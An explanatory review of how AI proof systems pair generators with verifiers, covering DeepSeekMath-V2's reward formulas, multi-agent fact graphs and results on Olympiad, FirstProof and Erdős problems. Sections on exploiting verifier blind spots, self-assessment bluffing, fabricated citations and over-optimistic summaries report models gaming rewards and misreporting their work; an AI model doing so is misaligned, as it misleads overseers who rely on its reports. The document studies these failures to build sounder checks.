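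Both verifiers used the same base model and neither had written the proof, so bluffing about one's own work can't easily explain why they disagreed. This supports the idea that context misleads verifiers. But the evidence comes from only one problem, and the history contained old drafts and reports, not the author's thinking tokens. A verifier that sees the author respond to each of its complaints may approve the proof for that reason alone.

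### Do stronger models still need a harness?

By the 2026 Olympiad, the strongest models had little left to gain on contest problems. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) gave the six problems to five models, which wrote their proofs in prose. Each model worked both in its developer's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a harness built by the team, in which agents propose and review proofs over many rounds. AutoFyn also searches small cases for counterexamples and checks calculations with algebra software.

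| Base model | Developer's agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The scores are out of 42, and those of the three weaker models are averages over three runs. A different model audited each proof, and three past Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. AutoFyn raised the average scores of all three weaker models from below the gold-medal cutoff of 29 to above it. It didn't help them with Problem 3, which none of them solved in any of their 18 runs across the two harnesses.

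The developers' agents are also harnesses, so this experiment compares two harnesses rather than a loop with a bare model. The harnesses also differ in running time, tools and access to reference material, so Hasan and colleagues don't claim to know what produced the gains.

Perfect scores make the Olympiad a poor test of what a harness adds to the best models. In July 2026, an AI model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to achieve a perfect score, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). A year earlier, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both scored 35.

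Weaker models still have room to improve, but a loop can't repair a fault that its verifier doesn't detect, however much computation remains. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, officially entered the 2026 contest and scored 30 points. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its verifier had credited both of those proofs, and a separate jury of models later did too.

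Research problems leave more room for improvement, even for the strongest models. FirstProof published the results of its third batch on October 14, 2026. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra with one call per problem solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports total costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. It warns that the two runs used different models and tools, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. A difference of two problems in ten could also be luck, although ProofCouncil had led by the same margin in the second batch.

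A harness doesn't guarantee a good result. MerLean, another system in the third batch, solved four problems, and Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Both did worse than a single call to GPT-6 Astra. Siege declined to answer five of the problems (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). In this batch a wrong solution could score below zero and a blank one scored zero, so declining was sometimes the better choice.

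*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) also describes a harness for formal proofs, which raised the number of Lean-Eval problems GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251 out of 304. The harness includes a store of notes as well as a verifier, so the increase doesn't measure the verifier's effect alone. But it shows that a harness can still greatly improve a strong model's results when the problems are hard enough.

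*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) collects cases where a harness succeeded and a model alone did not. Rethlas, a loop with one generator and one verifier, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a counterexample to a conjecture about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) in about five hours. The same model, at its strongest setting in the web interface, didn't finish the problem after two prompts. With GPT-6 Astra and a stricter verifier, Rethlas proved a conjecture in number theory without human help, while the model alone had needed many rounds of guidance.

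Liu helped develop these systems and selected the cases, so the cases show that harnesses can help strong models but not how often they do. Rethlas also has failures. On another matroid problem, it produced drafts in three runs, and its verifier accepted none of them.

Liu expects stronger models to make some parts of a harness unnecessary, especially detailed instructions and tricks for finding references. Pharos, a newer harness from the same group, kept the separate verifier but dropped a second model that an earlier system had consulted every hour or two. It also gives each agent harder tasks, which take one to two hours instead of about ten minutes.

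## How can a language model be trained to check proofs?

Huang and Yang's verifier is a general-purpose language model with a careful prompt. A developer can also train a model specifically to check proofs. Such a model can also provide the scores needed to train a generator of prose proofs by reinforcement learning.

The best-documented system of this kind is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give its reward formulas and most of its prompts in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They started from the observation that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

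### Learning from expert scores

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap

A proof that relies on a published result can't score 1 unless it also proves that result. The rule suits contests, but nearly every research paper would break it.

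For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive on the Art of Problem Solving website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for these problems and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and unreliable. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs.

If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for the score is

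1 − |s′ − s|.

A score that matches exactly earns a reward of 1, and one that is off by one level earns 0.5. Scoring a worthless proof 1 or a perfect proof 0 earns 0. The training procedure multiplies this reward by a format reward, which is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

The formula depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn the full reward while inventing faults. The draft proof about odd squares, for example, never mentions that k(k + 1) is even. If an expert gives it 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 but objects to the correct expansion of (2k + 1)² still earns the full reward. In a loop, a reviser following that verifier's report would try to repair a correct step and leave the real gap in place.

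### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, a check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated the reports of a first verifier at 0, 0.5 or 1, and these ratings became the training data for a second model, the meta-verifier. The verifier's new reward was a product:

format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

Because the terms multiply, a correct score can't make up for a report that contains only invented faults. The rewards for the odd-squares draft, which has an expert score of 0.5, are as follows.

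| Verifier's report | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap and also objects to a correct step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects only to a correct step | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the verifier missed the gap but still got a rating of 1, because the meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the faults that a report lists. If a report calls a proof completely correct, the meta-verifier must treat that report as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises a missed fault.

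This makes the meta-verifier's task much easier, because it never has to search a proof for errors. It also slightly discourages the verifier from reporting faults. Suppose the verifier finds a possible minor fault that is real with probability p. If it reports the fault and scores the proof 0.5, its reward is 1 when the fault is real and 0 otherwise, which averages p. If it doesn't report the fault and scores the proof 1, its reward is 0.5 when the fault is real and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − p/2. Reporting therefore gives a higher average reward only when p is above 2/3. With the score reward alone, the threshold would be 1/2.

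The effect seems to have been small in practice. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 warrants some caution because the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model in two ways, once rewarding only the right verdict and once also rewarding the reasoning behind it. On 94 held-out proofs, the first version rejected 67.3% of the wrong proofs and the second 72.1%, with almost no difference on correct ones. Their meta-verifier compares each report with an expert's written analysis, so unlike DeepSeek's, it can penalise missed faults.

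### Teaching the generator to admit its faults

With a verifier in hand, Shao and colleagues could train a generator. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they required the generator to follow every proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

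reward = format reward × (0.76 × P + 0.24 × A)

Here P is the verifier's score for the proof, and A is the reward for the generator's self-assessment. A is the score reward, which is based on comparing the generator's own score with the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification rating.

Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0. If the generator also scores the proof 0 and describes its real faults, A is 1 and the reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.24. If the generator claims that the proof is correct, its score is off by a full point, so A is 0 and the reward is 0.

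| Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, with the real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real faults | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A proof that the verifier scores at 1 earns at least 0.76, even if the generator assesses it badly, and no flawed proof can earn that much. The generator is therefore rewarded for assessing its proofs honestly, but an honest assessment of a flawed proof always earns less than a correct proof.

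This training comes close to testing whether bluffing explains the benefit of a separate check, since it teaches a generator to stop bluffing. But Shao and colleagues don't report how much a separate verifier still adds afterwards. They do report that the trained generator can rank its own work. They ran 32 attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, and the attempts the model rated highest were better than the average attempt. The self-assessment reward may not be essential. NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses most of DeepSeek's reward design but omits the self-assessment reward, and its system still reached the gold-medal threshold in 2026.

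### Labels without human annotators

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave annotators several verifier reports per proof to speed up the work, and then automated it. For each new proof:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports.
2. For every report that lists faults, the model writes m meta-verifications. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
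3. If at least k valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or out of the data.

These labels can be more accurate than a single reading by the verifier that produced them. If that verifier detects a certain fault in one reading out of ten, 30 independent readings will detect it at least once about 96% of the time. A new verifier trained on these labels can learn to detect such faults more reliably in one reading.

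But if the verifier never detects a mistake in a proof, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to approve the same mistake. In the last two rounds of training, this labelling procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no rate of agreement.

### The search and its results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 works on a pool of proofs. One model, the final generator, does all the writing and checking. It starts with 64 candidate proofs and writes 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. The harness selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. The model writes one revised proof from each pair, so a round can add 512 new candidates. The search runs for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes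 all 64 analyses.

A pool makes the search less likely to get stuck on one bad approach, but it takes a lot of computation. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of search with a much smaller model. The model's score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 40% to 54%, using about 17 times as many tokens.

With the full search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It solved eleven problems completely and made minor errors in the twelfth.

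Unnamed mathematical experts graded these proofs, and the system wasn't an official entrant in the contests. All the problems were public before the model's release, the Putnam ones for almost a year, so some may have been in its training data. Its score of five problems out of six matched the best systems of 2025, but later models have done better.

Another of the paper's results is much weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek's own final verifier graded the proofs. Unlike the other two models, DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier.

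### Exploiting the verifier's blind spots

If a verifier overlooks a certain kind of error, a proof with that error gets the same reward as a correct one, and the generator may learn to produce more such proofs. The reward would then keep rising even after the proofs had stopped improving.

Language-model judges have weaknesses that a generator could exploit. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judges giving credit to responses that contained only the problem and an error message, and to sound mathematics on the wrong topic. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model grader gave too much credit for polished frameworks without checking the conditions that made them valid. The grader was based on OpenAI's o3 and made the most errors on proofs by o3. This is worrying for any system whose generator and verifier share a base model.

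The clearest measurement of models exploiting a verifier comes from medicine and science, not mathematics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against two verifiers and compared the rewards with scores from a stronger reference panel. Rewards from the weaker verifier, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. With the other verifier, which agreed 92% of the time, the model kept improving until the end of training.

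DeepSeek's main defence is to improve the verifier at the start of each training round, using difficult proofs from the latest generator, so a trick that worked in one round may fail in the next. Reading a proof several times also catches faults that a single reading misses. Meta-verification doesn't help much, because it penalises the verifier for inventing faults, and the danger is that the verifier misses real ones.

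The self-assessment reward can make the problem worse. Suppose a proof has a fatal error that the verifier misses, giving P = 1. If the generator also scores the proof 1, its reward is 1. If it finds the error and scores the proof 0, its reward is only 0.76 because its score disagrees with the verifier's. This trains the generator to match the verifier's score, even when an honest assessment would be different.

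It is unclear whether this happened in DeepSeekMath-V2. The contest results show that training produced a strong prover, but Shao and colleagues didn't publish expert scores from successive stages of training. Those scores would show whether proof quality kept pace with the reward.

A later project offers some reassurance. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 to score another model's proofs during training. They considered this reward "more vulnerable to judge artifacts" than a check of final answers, so they replaced any response that contained stray formatting marks or severe repetition before the verifier read it. This filter blocks crude tricks but can't stop well-written false proofs. During this stage, the trained model's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1%.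 With a refinement loop added, it received full marks from human experts on five problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

Qu and colleagues trained their model, QED-Nano, against a language-model grader that had a marking scheme for each problem. A member of the team reviewed a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model had exploited the grader, but the review compared human judgements with the grader used for evaluation, not the one used for training. Accuracy on problems with a checkable final answer also rose, from 57.5% to 67.5%. This is better evidence that the improvement was real, because the model can't raise that accuracy by exploiting flaws in a proof grader.

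NVIDIA's team found that two differently trained verifiers can compensate for each other's errors. In an audit of 300 proofs, one verifier used alone approved eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of those.

### ProofVerifier and cheaper labels

Most teams can't pay experts to score thousands of proofs, so in *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on agreement between models. They had four language models write new proofs, reword official solutions, or fill in steps the team had hidden. Three models then made a total of five judgments of each proof, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five agreed.

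Human annotators checked samples from 30 groups of these proofs, and the team discarded 12 of the groups. In the other 18, the annotators agreed with the models' labels 94.3% of the time. The finished set has 20,904 examples and took under 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for full annotation. However, requiring unanimous labels removes the proofs on which models disagree, which are probably the ones a verifier most needs to learn from.

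ProofVerifier's reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, so random guessing earns it half the time. Yang and colleagues saw training collapse after the model earned rewards for garbled or repetitive reports that happened to end in the right verdict. They added a second language model to void the reward for such reports. They also stabilised training by mixing two ways of weighting the reports. Giving every report equal weight had made the verifier drift towards short, superficial approvals, and giving every token equal weight had made it long-winded.

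The largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%. ProofVerifier scored 81.3% on another team's benchmark, slightly below o3's 83.1%. These comparisons are with models from 2025.

### Labels from Lean

A proof assistant can provide training labels that don't depend mainly on a language model's judgment. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired every prose sentence with a matching Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the steps in order. A second model call set aside failures that seemed to involve only the Lean code, and the verifier was trained on the prose alone.

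This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation. The labels are noisy, because a correct sentence can come with faulty Lean code. In an audit of the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. On four of five benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on this data still beat one trained on human labels.

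### Trained verifiers against prompted models

Small trained verifiers still trail the best general models on most outside tests. On IMO-GradingBench, where models must tell fully correct proofs from the rest, the LeanPRM verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect proofs) was 66.4%. Claude Fable 5.1, with only a prompt, reached 85.4%. When choosing one proof out of 16, LeanPRM picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

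Kong and colleagues report the opposite result for their larger verifier, which was trained on expert annotations and accepts a proof only after eight approvals. It scored 82.1 on a combined measure of accepting correct proofs and rejecting wrong ones, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Its training data probably included other proofs of the same problems, which would make the test easier.

The trained verifier scored 79.1 with a single reading, and its lead came entirely from accepting more correct proofs. It accepted 81.4% of them, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5, which rejected slightly more of the wrong ones. So the training seems to have taught the model which omissions these experts consider gaps and which they accept as brevity, more than how to find errors that GPT-5.5 misses. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly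 suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improved its own trained judge's calibration, not its mathematical reasoning.

The distinction between trained and prompted verifiers is also becoming less clear. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a general reasoning model, with rewards like those used for DeepSeekMath-V2. A team that prompts such a model to check a proof is using one already trained on proof scores.

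## How do these loops handle long proofs and existing literature?

A basic loop keeps the whole proof in one text. In every round, the verifier reads all of it and the reviser may change any part. This works for an Olympiad solution of a few pages but works less well as the proof grows.

Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas (intermediate results), all correct, and the verifier wrongly objects to a correct lemma 1% of the time. The whole proof then passes a reading with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The rest of the time, the reviser reopens at least one correct lemma and may damage it. A loop that adds one lemma at a time and rechecks the whole proof each time also reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 lemmas, compared with 100 if it checks each lemma once.

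Models also work less well when their context is full of old material. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in Archon, their agent for writing Lean proofs. Archon gave up sooner on difficult lemmas when its context contained many failed attempts. On larger projects, it sometimes lost track of what it had tried and repeated approaches that had already failed.

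### Decomposition and theorem search

One remedy is to split the problem into parts. Ju and colleagues designed their Rethlas loop to do this in roughly the way a mathematician would. The generator chooses its own order of work, but on a hard problem it can:

1. Build examples and counterexamples, and search the literature.
2. Propose several plans, each of which splits the problem into subgoals.
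3. Try to prove each plan's subgoals, and record where it gets stuck.
4. If every plan fails, start parallel subagents, one per plan, and tell each about the difficulties found in all of them.
5. If those fail too, look for a common cause and draw up new plans.

Rethlas searches the literature with Matlas, a search engine that held about 13.6 million mathematical statements from preprints. Matlas represents each statement as a list of numbers and returns the statements whose lists are closest to the query's. The query can be a theorem, even one that the agent has only conjectured.

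This mattered for a question the mathematician D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about whether one property of certain rings (systems with addition and multiplication) implies a stronger one. Rethlas drew up three plans. Two failed, but while working on them it found a theorem by Jensen that has no obvious connection to the question. It used the theorem to make the remaining plan more concrete, and had a counterexample after about 45 minutes. *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports further solutions in the same field.

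Splitting a problem creates a new risk, because the subgoals can all be true and still not prove the theorem together. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check whether the subgoals imply the theorem, but in a prose system the verifier must judge this. Rethlas still collects all its lemmas in a single file, which it edits repeatedly.

### A list of unresolved issues

RMA, a system from Georgia Tech, also keeps the proof in one text but mostly avoids rewriting it. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RMA* that long proofs often fail because a necessary lemma is still unproved, even though the text reads as finished. A reviser may then polish the wording repeatedly without proving the lemma.

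RMA therefore stores issues separately from the proof, along with earlier versions, past attempts, notes on the literature and a glossary. In each round, a critic looks for gaps and ranks them from P0 to P3. A P0 issue invalidates the main conclusion or leaves an essential claim unsupported, while a P3 issue concerns only notation or presentation. Within each rank, issues that affect more of the later argument come first.

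The solver works on one issue at a time and returns a patch containing the exact passage to replace and the new text. The harness applies the patch only if it can find that passage unambiguously. If a second attempt at a patch fails, the solver falls back to a full rewrite. A program called the orchestrator selects the records that each agent sees and files the result, so the agents never write to the store directly. RMA can't declare a proof solved while any critical issue is open.

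Zhao and colleagues tested the memory on 30 research problems with known solutions, spending at most $100 on each. A language-model judge scored the proofs.

| What each agent could use | Judge's score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 2.6 |
| Only the previous round | 4.8 |
| The entire store at once | 3.4 |
| The store, cut off at the context limit | 5.7 |
| Records selected for the task | 8.5 |

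Agents shown everything did nearly as badly as agents with no memory. Irrelevant material may not be the only reason, since the huge inputs also affected whether runs finished properly.

Mathematicians then graded proofs from the full system and from a version that kept only a summary of earlier work, without knowing which version had written each proof. They passed 25 of 30 proofs from the full system and 16 from the other. The verdicts differed on 17 problems, and on 13 of those only the full system's proof passed. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

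In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave a plain critique-and-revise loop the same $1,850 budget as RMA for FirstProof's second batch. It solved four problems and RMA solved eight, so extra spending doesn't explain RMA's lead. But RMA's solver receives the whole current proof with every issue, so its context grows with the proof.

### A shared graph of facts

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) splits up the proof itself. It takes the generator and verifier from Rethlas and runs several generators, called workers, in parallel. The workers build a shared fact graph. Each fact consists of a statement, a proof that the verifier has accepted, and the identifiers of the earlier facts that the proof uses.

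A worker looks up the few facts it needs, proves one new claim and submits it. A copy of the verifier with no memory of earlier submissions reads the claim, its proof and the facts it cites. If the verifier approves, the claim enters the graph; otherwise, the worker revises the proof and tries again. A main agent plans the search and assigns the work but leaves the detailed proofs to the workers, so even a promising plan needs a proof before it can become a fact.

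The workers and the main agent can all write plans, dead ends and counterexamples to a separate memory without approval. They can take ideas from it, but nothing in it counts as proved.

Liu and colleagues gave Danus and Rethlas the same problem about matroids. In three runs, Rethlas never produced a proof that passed its verifier. Danus solved the problem in about five days with seven workers. Its graph grew to 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depended on 664 of them, in chains of up to 54.

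Liu and colleagues credit the organisation of the agents for Danus's success, since both systems used the same models for proving and checking. But Danus also had more workers and could consult a stronger model, GPT-5.5 Pro. We can't tell from one problem how much of the success came from the graph and how much from the extra computation.

The model can also introduce errors when it turns a graph of correct facts into a readable paper, because it shortens proofs and joins facts whose statements don't quite fit together. Danus therefore sends the finished paper through the verifier again. Even so, the matroid paper's human authors found a lemma without a valid proof, though the lemma was true and could be proved briefly.

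### Memory across problems

Ansatz, from a team based mainly at UCLA, adds a second graph for the search itself. It links plans to the obstacles and counterexamples that affect them. A failed plan stays connected to the evidence against it, so a worker who considers the plan later can find out why it failed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* sets out which agents may change what:

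| Action | Who may do it |
| --- | --- |
| Add a fact | Workers, if a fresh verifier approves |
| Remove a fact | The main agent |
| Record a plan, obstacle or counterexample | Workers and the main agent |
| Link these records | Workers |
| Score how promising a plan is | The curator, a separate agent |
| Record a lesson for later projects | The curator |

Workers can also search the facts, failures and lessons of earlier projects. One lesson might be not to score a plan highly for splitting a problem into local pieces until someone has proved that the pieces fit together. Before anyone can cite a fact from another project, a worker has to prove it again and the verifier has to accept it. This makes it harder for an error in one project to spread to the next.

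On FirstProof's second batch, Ansatz solved nine problems and part of the tenth, according to its own model-based grading. The team counted this as ten passes and compared it with four reduced versions:

- With a plain notebook in place of the fact graph, it passed eight.
- Without the exploration graph and curator, it passed seven.
- With workers approving their own claims, it passed six.
- Without advice on strategy from a separate model call, it passed six.

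The reduced versions had no access to earlier projects, but they also had five workers instead of the full system's ten and stopped under different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of that access. The full system searched earlier projects 315 times, but the count doesn't show whether the results helped.

A large store of facts isn't a sign of progress either. Ansatz produced 4,102 of its 5,013 facts on the problem it only partly solved, while another hard problem needed only 586.

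### When a false lemma enters the graph

Workers cite facts without proving them again, so one false fact can support many others. The Ansatz team illustrates this with four deliberately simple results:

- **Lemma 1:** The sum of two even integers is even.
- **Lemma 2:** The product of two odd integers is even.
- **Theorem:** The square of an odd integer is even, by Lemma 2.
- **Corollary:** The square of a positive odd integer is even, by the theorem.

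Lemma 2 is false, since 3 × 5 = 15. Suppose the verifier misses the error and accepts the lemma. When a worker submits the theorem, the verifier receives Lemma 2 as an established fact. An odd square is a product of two odd integers, so the theorem follows from the lemma, and the verifier approves it without making a second mistake. It approves the corollary in the same way.

Worse, if another worker proves that the product of two odd integers is odd, the graph contains a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the one the system was asked to prove.

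Both Danus and Ansatz deal with a discovered error by revocation. If D(u) is the set of facts whose proofs lead back to a fact u, directly or through other facts, the system removes

R(u) = {u} ∪ D(u).

Here, revoking Lemma 2 also removes the theorem and the corollary, while Lemma 1 stays. Revocation would also remove a true result if its only recorded proof used Lemma 2, and a worker would have to prove it another way. But revocation follows only the dependencies that workers have declared, so a proof that relies on Lemma 2 without citing it stays in the graph.

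Revocation also depends on someone noticing the error. In six case studies, Danus needed revocation once, after it had relied on a published paper with a wrong definition of "nilpotent". The verifier treats cited references as correct, so it accepted the facts built on that definition. Human experts found the gap in Danus's finished paper. Danus then revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof.

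Long chains need a very accurate verifier. If each of the 664 facts behind the matroid theorem had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 51% chance that all of them were right. At 1%, that chance would be about one in 800. Liu and colleagues report almost no false acceptances, but they base this mostly on expert checks of the final papers, so an error among the 2,493 facts that the matroid proof didn't use could easily have gone unnoticed.

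Letting workers approve their own claims seems much riskier. In the Ansatz version that did this, workers rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier later rechecked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, which reduced the system's apparent solutions from seven to six. The 206 weren't a random sample, and some of the new objections may have been mistaken.

### Search tools and citation errors

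Research proofs rely on published theorems, and a model working from memory may make up theorems. Feng and colleagues give an example from a model without internet search. When asked about a particular knot, the model based its proof on "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent 2013 paper, for which it gave authors, a journal and page numbers.

Internet access alone didn't solve the problem. After extensive training in using search and browsing, the model behind Aletheia invented far fewer papers, but it still misreported real ones. In one answer it credited Galambos (1976), a real paper, with a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. The supposed result was that, for almost all integers, each prime factor beyond a certain point is larger than the product of all the smaller ones.

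This kind of error takes longer to catch because a reader who only looks up the title will find a real paper. Rethlas's verifier therefore has instructions to check that the cited theorem exists, that its conditions hold, and that its terms mean the same thing in the paper and the proof.

An agent can cite a real theorem and still misread it. Working from a PDF, Danus read a theorem's condition "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3". It then reported that it couldn't settle the three-dimensional case, and a human expert later pointed out the mistake.

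Feng and colleagues also let Aletheia run Python code, expecting fewer calculation errors, but the improvement was marginal. They suggest that Gemini was already good at these calculations and that further gains may need more specialised tools.

### Runs with many agents

Danus usually runs three to nine workers. Every hour or two, the main agent reads their logs and the graph, writes a summary and reassigns the workers. Because models tend to summarise too optimistically, the main agent is instructed not to give numerical estimates of progress. For each stalled approach, it must also state whether only the method failed or whether there is evidence against the statement itself.

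*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter controls. An orchestrator keeps a graph of tasks and starts any whose prerequisites are complete. It also keeps a ledger of each task's owner and status that only it can edit, so a worker can't mark its own task as finished. Each agent writes only in its own folder and passes on files instead of conversations, which keeps contexts short and stops unchecked errors from spreading. When a task fails, the orchestrator can give it to a fresh agent, return to planning or try a new approach. The system solved 11 problems in two months, but we can't tell from those results how much each rule contributed.

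Most of the computation in such runs still goes into finding proofs. In Ansatz's run on the second batch, workers used 76% of the 922 million recorded tokens and the verifier used 15%. Liu and colleagues found that extra workers help when a route to the proof exists and only has to be found, but that when the problem needs a new idea, the workers repeat themselves and produce many shallow results.

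Much larger runs have taken place, but fewer details about them are public. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu credits OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to "a large swarm of agents" but doesn't describe how the agents divided the work. One main agent could hardly read all the logs of a very large swarm, so a run that size probably needs several layers of coordination.

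## What happened when a loop was given research problems?

When Google DeepMind gave Aletheia hundreds of open problems, it was sometimes unclear whether a statement was true, whether someone had already proved it, or what the person who posed it meant. Research problems can raise these difficulties, whereas Olympiad problems have clear statements and known solutions.

### 700 problems from Paul Erdős

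The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved questions in his papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved. AI systems had solved a few of the others, but people mostly publicise successes, so these cases showed little about how often the systems failed.

DeepMind ran Aletheia from December 2 to 9, 2025, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Tony Feng and 23 co-authors describe the study in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), and Feng and colleagues summarise the results in their paper on Aletheia.

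The loop's verifier approved answers to 212 of the problems. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down. Specialists then studied the remaining answers and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The team could not settle 12 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows.

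| Verdict | Answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but only for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to check from 700 to 212. More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong, whereas over 82% of the answers Aletheia gave on DeepMind's PhD-level exercises were right.

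On very hard problems, even a fairly good verifier approves mostly wrong drafts because it sees so few correct ones. This can happen without the verifier getting any worse. Suppose it approves every correct draft and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 100 drafts are correct, it approves 50 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones, so 83% of its approvals are right. If only 14 of 700 drafts are correct, it approves those 14 and about 137 wrong ones, so only 9% of its approvals are right.

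### What the 13 correct answers were worth

| Type of result | Number | Erdős problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part of the problem | 2 | 654, 1040 |
| Own solution, but an earlier one existed | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Existing solution found in the literature | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

So nine of the 13 problems weren't really open. Problem 397, from 1980, is nearly identical to a question on a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have realised they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of these problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

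The team searched Aletheia's logs from the four rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions. The base model could still have learned the ideas during training. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", where a model may reproduce someone's argument without any record of where it came from.

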